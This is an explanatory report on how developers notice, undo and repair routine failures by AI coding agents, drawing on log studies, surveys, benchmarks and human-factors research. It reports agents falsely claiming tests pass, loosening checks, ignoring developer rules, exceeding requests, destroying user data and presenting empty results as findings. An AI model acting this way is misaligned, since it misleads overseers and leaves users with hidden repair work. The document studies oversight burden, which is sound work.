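# The human work of recovering from routine AI agent failures

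## What counts as a routine failure, and what does recovery involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, with software tools or in the physical world, towards a goal a person has set. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and robotaxis carry passengers through traffic. Agents also make mistakes, mostly small ones, which a person usually has to find and fix. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, examined the same kind of work in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits decades before AI agents existed.

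In an ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix how one web page displays dates. The agent fixes it, but also rewrites a function that other pages share and edits two unrelated configuration files. It finishes by reporting that all tests pass. Nothing has crashed, but the developer now has a fair amount of unplanned work.

### From noticing to a working result

The developer first has to notice the failure, and the agent's cheerful message makes that harder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected real sessions in which a user disputed the agent's account of its work and the agent then conceded. In one, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to set the tables up and wrote that this ensured they would exist. The user found out that the edit had fixed nothing only by restarting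 the server and getting the same errors. The agent re-examined its set-up routine only after the user objected. The routine was throwing away every database command because each one began with a comment.

If the agent is still running, someone has to stop it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One had tried correcting agents mid-task but found that the agent "doesn't get back on track", and now stops it, rewrites the request and starts again.

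The next step is to find out what the agent changed. Software can list every altered line, but the list does not show which lines matter. Another interviewed developer wanted to make a change about as small as a font size in agent-written code, and spent "quite a bit of time" just understanding the code.

Some of the extra edits may be worth keeping. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested 7,660 successful agent patches by reverting each block of changes on its own and rerunning the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. But 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer might welcome. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code. About 11% of the agents' code blocks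 on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the human patches. However, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaves. The developer with the date problem can probably skim an added test but needs to read the rewritten shared function.

Undoing is easy when a saved copy exists. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that developers most often took over the work when an agent had exceeded the request. They suggest this is because clicking "undo" takes less effort than describing a rollback, the return of files to an earlier saved state, in words. But a full rollback would also throw out the date fix, so the developer has to separate the good edit from the bad ones.

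A user's short complaint can start a much longer repair. In another session from Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent did most of the repair, but the user had to question its claim that the work was finished. The agent had merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user pointed out that the pull request, the page where the project would accept the changes, still showed conflicts. The agent tried a different branch name, which didn't help. It eventually discovered that it had uploaded the work to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the work there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

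Then the developer checks the repair, and possibly everything else again, because a second attempt may change parts that the first one left alone. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees complained about this. Finally, the developer adjusts the instructions to try to prevent the same failure from happening again. One interviewee kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions. Agents do not always follow such instructions, so this step makes a repeat less likely but does not rule it out.

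Recovery covers everything from noticing a failure to having working, checked results again. The recovery burden is the total human time, attention and stress that recovery takes across all failures. It is measured as a total because a repair that is trivial once becomes part of the job when it has to be done every day.

This burden falls on the overseer, meaning whoever is expected to watch, approve, correct or take over from an agent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they allow one person to be both user and overseer. They also require oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns the role and trains people for it. The developer with the date problem barely meets that standard, because nobody appointed or trained them to oversee the agent.

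### Routine failures, disasters and attacks

Routine failures are the kinds that people should expect to recur in normal use and can usually repair, which excludes rare disasters. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted help with passwordless login. The agent repeatedly changed the cloud configuration in ways that recreated, or threatened to recreate, the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed users' data. Tang and colleagues judged only 11 of their 16,118 episodes to involve damage that was hard to reverse. Whether a failure is routine depends on where the agent is working as much as on what it does, because overstepping in a text file and in a live account system are much the same behaviour and differ in whether anyone can restore the old state.

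Deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions in material the agent will read (prompt injection), differ from routine failures because the attacker chooses the timing and adapts to defences. Experience with ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed.

The most important distinction among routine failures, for the overseer, is whether they are visible or silent. In one visible failure described by Tang and colleagues, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's command line did not accept, and an error appeared at once. Agents were unusually likely to correct such errors without being asked.

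A silent failure produces no error or warning, so a person must go looking for it. The message "all tests pass" can appear despite several such failures. The agent may never have run the tests, which *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, calls an "unverified success claim". Somebody may also have weakened the tests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulated workplace in which a colleague has loosened a failing check so that it accepts a wrong answer as well as the right one. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from the AI company Anthropic, took over responsibility for vouching for the tests, noticed the loosened check, and told the person responsible for the release that the tests had not changed. In other cases, the tests do pass but miss the real problem. Yang and colleagues report an agent that tested a plugin against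 a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

A reviewer can learn from the command log that a reported test run never happened, and from an older copy of the test file that a check was loosened. If a test does not cover the broken part, there may be no sign of the problem until somebody uses the software.

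### Approving, watching and reviewing

How much of the recovery work a person does, and when, depends on how they oversee the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These categories can overlap. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, counts periodically reading logs as a form of being on the loop. This section calls the three approaches approving each action, watching and intervening, and reviewing afterwards, and describes what each leaves to the developer with the date problem.

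| Arrangement | Noticing | Stopping and undoing | Repairing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The developer reads every proposed edit before it happens | A refusal stops the edit; there is nothing to undo unless the developer approves a bad one | The developer redirects the agent and checks the finished whole |
| Watching and intervening | The developer has to be looking when the agent strays | The developer halts the agent and undoes its unwanted edits so far | The developer restarts or completes a half-done job, then checks it |
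| Reviewing afterwards | The developer reconstructs events from the changed files and the agent's report | It is too late to stop anything, and later work may rest on the bad edit | The developer faces the whole repair at once |

How safe approval is depends on what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action gives the person no control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents produce streams of small actions, each of little consequence, with no obvious point at which a person should make a decision.

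Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval of each action by default when the company studied its use, and some people worked that way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that approving each action in a long task is impossible by construction. But users did approve fewer actions manually as they gained experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

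Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced people switch from approving to active monitoring. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely watched an agent work and mostly relied on reviewing the result. The two accounts can be reconciled. Interruptions in 9% of turns are weak evidence of how closely people watched the rest, and 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which a person can sometimes notice without reading the output. The interviewees also handed over fairly small tasks, which left less to watch. Much of the monitoring is probably an occasional glance followed by a review.

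Three terms from human-factors research describe what goes wrong for the overseer. Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings or requests because most of them need no action. It is called approval fatigue when the requests are approval prompts, which ask a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who no longer look closely at what they approve. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next; a developer who returns from lunch to forty changed files has to rebuild it. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its overseer did not expect, or fails to do what the overseer expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that pilots did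 not know about forced the nose down in two fatal accidents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this kind of job goes badly long before coding agents existed. Designers automate partly because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and nobody gives much thought to whether those tasks make a sensible job. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

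Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute for trying things and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the plant's present state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once on an alarm doesn't have that time, and the alarm usually means that something unusual is happening, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation.

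People are also poor at monitoring. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings does not help, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore held that "automatic systems should fail obviously", a rule an agent breaks whenever it reports success after loosening a test.

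Mitchell and colleagues argue that the ironies apply to AI agents, and the interviews with developers give this argument some support. Several developers said they felt increasingly distant from code they had not written. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language this developer had not known a month earlier, so there was no earlier skill in Go to decay.

Bainbridge qualified her argument in two ways. Her operators worked under time pressure, and she thought people without it could be impressive problem solvers. A developer can often leave broken code until the morning, but a robotaxi stuck at a junction needs help right away. She also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Routine agent failures may give people that practice now, at least in diagnosis and repair, but they get less of it as agents improve. Her final irony was that the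 most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

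## How often do agents fail in everyday use, and who puts it right?

Most benchmarks give an agent a complete task and grade the result, so no person has to object, explain or clean up. Logs of programmers at work do show people doing this. Tang and colleagues made the largest count of failures from such logs, using 20,574 sessions across 1,639 code repositories.

### Counting developers' objections

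Of the sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. They date from September 2024 to April 2026 and mostly involve agents built into a code editor. The other 5,785 came from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects logs that developers agreed to publish. Those developers mostly worked at the command line, a text window where agents tend to take on broader jobs, such as putting a new version of a website online.

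Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or complained in the chat. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. The model wrote a short record with quotations for each breakdown, producing 29,896 candidates. Many were wrong. Some described behaviour that no developer had complained about, and others described missing work that the agent might have done outside the log. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

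GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes by form. About 30% had more than one form, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | All episodes | Code editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule the developer set | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | The developer wants a minimal database change; the agent builds a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | The developer asks for pages of results; the agent adds endless scrolling |
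| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | The agent declares all ten tasks complete, and the feature fails on its next use |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | The agent insists that the files in an error message do not exist |
| Exceeding the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | The developer asks why a slide is landscape; the agent changes the slide |
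| Botching a command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | The agent uses a wrong path or a malformed command |

Rule-breaking episodes were the largest group, and Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of them to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and some marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. In 27.56% of the false reports, the agent had also broken one of the developer's rules, often while reporting that it had followed it.

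The editor and command-line columns differ a lot, but the two groups used different agents for different work, so the interface may account for little of the difference.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In another 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in most of the rest it was unclear from the log whether the agent had done any damage. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. Damage was usually limited to the code or the task in hand, but 18.51% of damage cases affected the wider project, for example when an agent put the wrong page on a live site. The split between wasted effort and easily reversed damage is rough, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgement of severity in only 64% of a sample of 100. When Tang and colleagues used a different model to rerun the analysis on 500 sessions, they again found very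 little serious damage.

These figures describe what happened when a person was there to step in. Tang and colleagues argue that developers were dealing with the failures before the effects could spread, so the low damage is poor evidence that the agents are safe if left alone.

There is much less evidence about who fixed the failures. Only 9.33% of episodes (1,504) reached a resolution visible in the conversation. For the rest, the logs don't show whether anyone fixed the problem. People tend to report a failure and then say nothing when the next attempt works.

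Among the 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. So where the repair is visible, the person usually notices and explains the failure, and the agent fixes it. But these user-prompted repairs make up only about 8.5% of all episodes, so the 91.49% figure doesn't describe the whole set.

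### What the count misses

Every episode starts from a developer's objection, so the method favours failures that a person had to point out. It misses cases where an agent breaks a test, reads the error and repairs the code before the developer notices. The 2.99% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often agents fix their own mistakes.

Repairs that people make themselves are also undercounted. Tang and colleagues recorded a takeover only when the developer mentioned it to the agent, so the count misses developers who corrected a line in the editor, or threw away the agent's work and closed the chat, without comment. They also point out that developers are more likely to mention some failures than others. A developer is likely to say so when the agent ignores an instruction, but a small bug may be quicker to fix than to describe. The real gap between broken rules and faulty code is therefore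 probably narrower than the table suggests.

Failures that nobody noticed are not counted. The second pass discarded roughly 5,300 candidates because the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Many of these must have been false alarms, since plenty of developers are happy with work they did not exactly ask for. Some may have been unnoticed failures, but the logs do not show which.

A broader dataset, released by Baumann and colleagues in September 2026, covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. They pushed back after the agent had finished in another 45.7%, so they interrupted or pushed back in 50.2% of turns overall.

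That figure is far higher than Tang and colleagues' count of about 5 episodes per 100 turns at the command line, which comes partly from the same sessions. Much of the difference must come from definitions. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately, so an argument that runs for six messages can count six times, whereas Tang and colleagues would normally record one episode. Pushback also includes cases where the user supplies missing information or changes the approach, as when one user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. Some of that is normal when working with anyone. A language model also assigned these labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value. The rate of failures that users notice probably lies between 5% and 50% of turns.

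In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last action was to finish planning and move on to the work, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all actions. Some users evidently read the plan, dislike it and stop the agent while there is still little or nothing to undo. Users had few other chances to step in, since Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit, which is a change saved to the project's permanent record. Humans deleted 29.8% before committing. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code had not reappeared in any form. A deleted line is not always a failure, because programmers try things out and drop them, but someone had to read enough of the code to decide to delete it.

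The survival of agent-written code does not prove its quality either. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code (vibe coding), 65.0% of its lines survived. But an automated scanner found that those commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny, in which case part of the apparent improvement comes from failures that nobody had yet found.

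Tang and colleagues used the April release of the same dataset, which had a survival rate of 44.3%. Some of the rise to 59.4% may be progress, but the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the later figure comes from a different set of people using a different mix of tools. Pushback also rose over the same months, from 41% of turns in the April release.

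Both releases miss the worst sessions, those in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the logging tool publishes a session only with the code it led to. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would drop to 58.6.

### What users complain about

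Users often complain about agents that run for an hour and get nowhere, but none of the seven forms in the table fits this failure. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories in seven groups, a scheme they named MANDATE. It covers how an agent goes about its work and leaves out plain inability, such as failing to solve a hard programming problem.

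| Group | Share of reported failures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores instructions or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Exceeds its authority, or asks permission when it need not |
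| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters, gives way too easily or sounds too certain |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check and misses the purpose |

The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The next most common complaints were that agents ignored instructions (13.0%), departed from the plan (11.5%) and claimed to have done work they had not done (10.3%).

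These figures are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys or alarms them. To get closer to ordinary experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, most of them heavy users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the one from Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical order). The most familiar failure was an agent giving in to the user against the evidence, which 15 of 17 people had experienced. Overdone flattery or apology (13 of 16) and unwarranted confidence (13 of 17) followed. Running without progress was common in the survey too (11 of 17), while only 1 of 14 people had seen an agent expose private information.

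Memory is also a poor guide to how often agents fail. Before presenting the scenarios, the researchers asked all the participants to recall a failure of their own. Only about half described a specific one, and nobody mentioned flattery. People may get so used to small failures that they stop thinking of them as failures.

The survey recorded only whether a failure had ever happened, so a daily failure counts the same as one that happened once. With 14 to 17 people per category, a few different answers could also easily change the order. MANDATE is therefore good evidence of the range of things that go wrong, but little evidence of how many of them a user should expect in a week.

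Its most worrying finding is that people expected the categories of failure they considered more serious to be harder to spot, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking and claiming work that never happened were all rated serious and hard to spot. Since recovery cannot begin until someone notices the failure, these could do harm for a long time.

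However, the survey collected opinions about scenarios and did not test whether anyone would catch the failure. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. A larger share of a rare failure's ratings comes from people who are imagining it, and this alone would make it seem more serious and harder to notice. People can also report a failure only if they noticed it at the time, so the group with experience leaves out everyone who missed it, much as Tang and colleagues' logs do. The finding is plausible, but it needs to be tested with an experiment that plants failures and records who finds them.

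Mittal and colleagues also asked what people do afterwards. One participant listed everything the agent had changed, threw all of it away and did the intended fix by hand. This person rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, so ratings of severity can miss most of the recovery burden. (How many minutes such repairs take is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

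As a long-term remedy, people who had experienced a failure most often changed their instructions (36% of remedies). They tended to restrict the agent's permissions after it had overstepped, and to check its work themselves after a false report. People who only imagined the failure were more inclined to restrict permissions. Checking by hand adds the most to users' daily work, because they have to do it even when nothing has gone wrong.

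### Where failure rates stand now

Failure rates have been falling, at least as measured by developers' objections. In Tang and colleagues' fitted trend, the rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 turns each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn. As the overall rate fell, broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code and misdiagnosis shrank.

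Mittal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend on Reddit, where complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the total, and complaints about wasted time and money grew. The two trends are compatible because the percentages are based on different sets of complaints. Tang and colleagues have no category for a stalled or expensive agent, so a surge in those complaints would shrink every other share on Reddit without changing the shares in their study.

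Most of this evidence predates the current models. The most useful test of the current models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to hand its own staff's work to AI. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

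Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, despite the score of 65%. Somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake, and some were well hidden. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed.

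The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard. Two of the six lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Every attempt failed by this standard, but this doesn't mean that agents fail 100% of the time in everyday use. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the results on the remaining tasks will always look bad. The results do show that, on work of this difficulty, a person still has to check everything the best models produce.

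Other evidence suggests that this checking is getting harder. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark from long office projects with thousands of scattered files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, scored highest but met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weak models' failures were easy to spot because they missed whole files or returned unusable work. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources.

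Older kinds of failure also persist. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and complains that it is bad at working out what the user wanted and often goes beyond it. These are impressions from one writer and the users he follows, but they fit Tang and colleagues' finding that misreading and overreach occur together, with a misreading also present in 39.29% of the episodes in which an agent exceeded the request.

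### Fewer failures per task, more failures per day

Even when an agent's failure rate falls steeply, people can have more failures to repair if they also give it more tasks. Suppose someone gives an agent 10 tasks a day and 20% fail, which leaves two failures to deal with. If the agent improves until only 5% fail, and the user is encouraged to give it 60 tasks a day, there will be three. At 40 tasks a day, the number of failures would have stayed at two.

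The work of noticing failures grows even faster. If the failures are silent, the user has to check every result to find them. That means 10 checks to find two failures before the improvement and 60 checks to find three after it, or 20 checks per failure instead of five.

In Tang and colleagues' data, command-line agents had 5.1 failure episodes per 100 turns, 61% lower than the 13.2 for agents in code editors. But command-line sessions ran longer, so the difference per session was smaller. The published shares imply about 0.68 episodes per command-line session, about 20% lower than the 0.85 per editor session.

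It is harder to tell whether the volume of tasks is growing faster than agents' reliability is improving. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that, by Epoch's upper estimate, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Both figures suggest many more tasks overall, but neither measures how many tasks each person hands over, which is needed for the comparison.

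People may also respond to better agents by giving them longer tasks. Forecasters often measure progress by how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a fixed success rate such as 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that this length is much shorter in real work than benchmarks imply. At OpenAI it still grew between June and October 2026, though more slowly than in the forecasts he criticises. A user who always delegates the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time will still see one in five fail, and the failed tasks will get longer as agents improve.

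## How much human time does recovery cost?

A person who delegates a task to an agent has to explain it, review the result and, if the agent has failed, put things right. The expected human time per task is therefore:

briefing time + review time + (probability of failure × recovery time)

Delegation saves time only if this total is lower than the time the person would need to do the task alone. Review is counted separately because people have to review successful work too, so recovery time here starts once the person reviewing finds a problem. The agent's working time doesn't count as long as the person can do something else meanwhile. Recovery time has to be an average over all failures, and a single day-long repair can raise that average a lot.

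### Two break-even cases

Suppose a task would take someone 60 minutes alone. Briefing the agent takes 5 minutes and reviewing its work takes 10. If the agent fails, recovery takes another 75 minutes, longer than the task itself, because the person has to work out what the agent did and undo it before doing the job properly. Each success therefore saves 45 minutes and each failure wastes 30. The person breaks even when 60% of attempts fail, so an agent that fails half the time still saves time overall.

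Now suppose a person could do the task alone in 30 minutes, and that using the agent takes 5 minutes of briefing, 15 of review and, if it fails, 45 of recovery. A success saves only 10 minutes and a failure wastes 35, so the break-even failure rate drops to about 22%. An agent that fails 30% of the time would, on average, save about 22 minutes on the longer task and waste 3 or 4 on the shorter one.

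In general, the break-even failure rate is the time the person would need to do the task alone, minus briefing and review time, all divided by recovery time. A flawed draft can still be useful, so recovery does not always mean starting again. If recovering from a failure on the 60-minute task took 30 minutes instead of 75, a failed attempt would take 45 minutes of the person's time in total, and delegation would save time even if every attempt failed.

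### Failures that the review misses

Both cases assume that the review catches every failure. A missed failure takes no time to repair on the day, but somebody has to deal with it later, which often takes longer. The last row of this table assumes that the review misses a quarter of failures and that each missed failure takes ten hours to sort out.

| | 60-minute task | 30-minute task |
|---|---|---|
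| Briefing and review | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Recovery from a failure that the review catches | 75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Break-even failure rate if the review catches everything | 60% | 22% |
| Break-even failure rate if it misses a quarter of failures | 22% | 5% |

A longer review catches more mistakes but takes more time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses search theory to work out how long a review should last. If a draft contains a mistake, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Each extra minute is less likely than the last to find a mistake, so beyond some point checking takes more time than it saves on average. A reviewer who stops at that point misses mistakes in a share κ ÷ (c − R) of drafts, where c is the time lost to a missed mistake and R is the time needed to repair one caught in review. If κ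 is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, that share is about 0.85%.

The agent's failure rate does not appear in that expression. If 20% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each draft, and if 2% do, about 4 minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake. In this model, a better agent saves review time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until mistakes become so rare that checking is no longer worth the time.

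The exact result depends on the assumed search curve and on the reviewer knowing how often the agent fails. Lijo calculates what happens when a reviewer believes a fairly unreliable agent is ten times more reliable than it is. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each task, which would look like an improvement if only the reviewer's time were measured, but total time rises by 33.5 minutes once the extra missed mistakes are included.

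Lijo re-analyses an experiment with a similar result, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants used a chatbot, so they had no agent's actions to undo.

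### OpenAI's version of the sum

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, includes a similar calculation. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The formula adds the model's working time to the review time, then adds the full 404 minutes for doing the task by hand whenever the expert does not prefer the model's work.

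GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, roughly 90 times faster than the experts. But graders preferred its work only 39% of the time. Adding 109 minutes for review and a 61% chance that the expert has to redo the 404-minute task brings the expected total to about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone. On these figures, using a model saves time only if it fails less than about 72% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, failed 87.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the experts down.

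Asking for another draft can take longer than taking over, because each draft needs another review. An expert who kept asking GPT-5 until satisfied would be 1.39 times as fast as one working alone. With GPT-4o, the same approach would take about 880 minutes on a job that takes an expert 404 minutes alone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates underrate the models, since people improve their prompts and get quicker at reviewing.

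The formula also counts every draft that the expert did not prefer as a complete loss, which is pessimistic. When other experts examined GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If those were the only drafts that needed redoing, GPT-5 would make experts about 2.2 times as fast. Lijo calculates that even if no draft needed repair, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

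Other omissions make the models look better than they should. The formula leaves out the time needed to brief the model, because GDPval's tasks come with full instructions. It also assumes that the review finds every mistake, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic ones. Graders rated about 3% of the losing drafts as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all drafts. If experts missed all of these and each took about a working week to fix, the lost time would cancel out the 44 minutes saved per task.

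### Prevention takes time too

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they put a lot of effort into preventing failures. The researchers divide the developers' oversight into setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards. Only the last clearly appears in the formula, as review time. The other three belong mostly under briefing.

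Setting limits takes time mostly at the start. Some interviewees spent a long time configuring their agents, while others used the default settings. Two hours spent writing standing instructions works out to three minutes per task over the next 40 tasks, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a few repairs. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in a trial described below wrote that repeatedly cleaning up the same small breaches of coding conventions used up some of the time AI had saved. Standing instructions would have prevented many of these breaches, but the developer had been too lazy to write any.

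Planning takes time on every task. One interviewee writes the crucial part of the code by hand when the agent's plan keeps missing the point. Another has an agent research the problem and explain it, asks follow-up questions, and then has a second agent write the prompt for the actual work. Several break large tasks into small pieces they can test separately, so that a mistake affects fewer files. In the 60-minute example, ten extra minutes of planning save time overall if they reduce the failure rate by more than about 13 percentage points or make repairs quicker. The interviewees could not do this calculation because they didn't know in advance how much guidance an agent would need.

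Monitoring seems to have taken the developers little effort, because they relied mostly on signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. Review took more effort, though the amount varied with the stakes. One developer approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter.

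Reviewing again after each attempted fix also makes recovery longer. If the first two fixes fail in the 60-minute example, the person has spent at least 20 more minutes reading before the third attempt begins. Some interviewees saved review time by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts increase the share of failures that the review misses.

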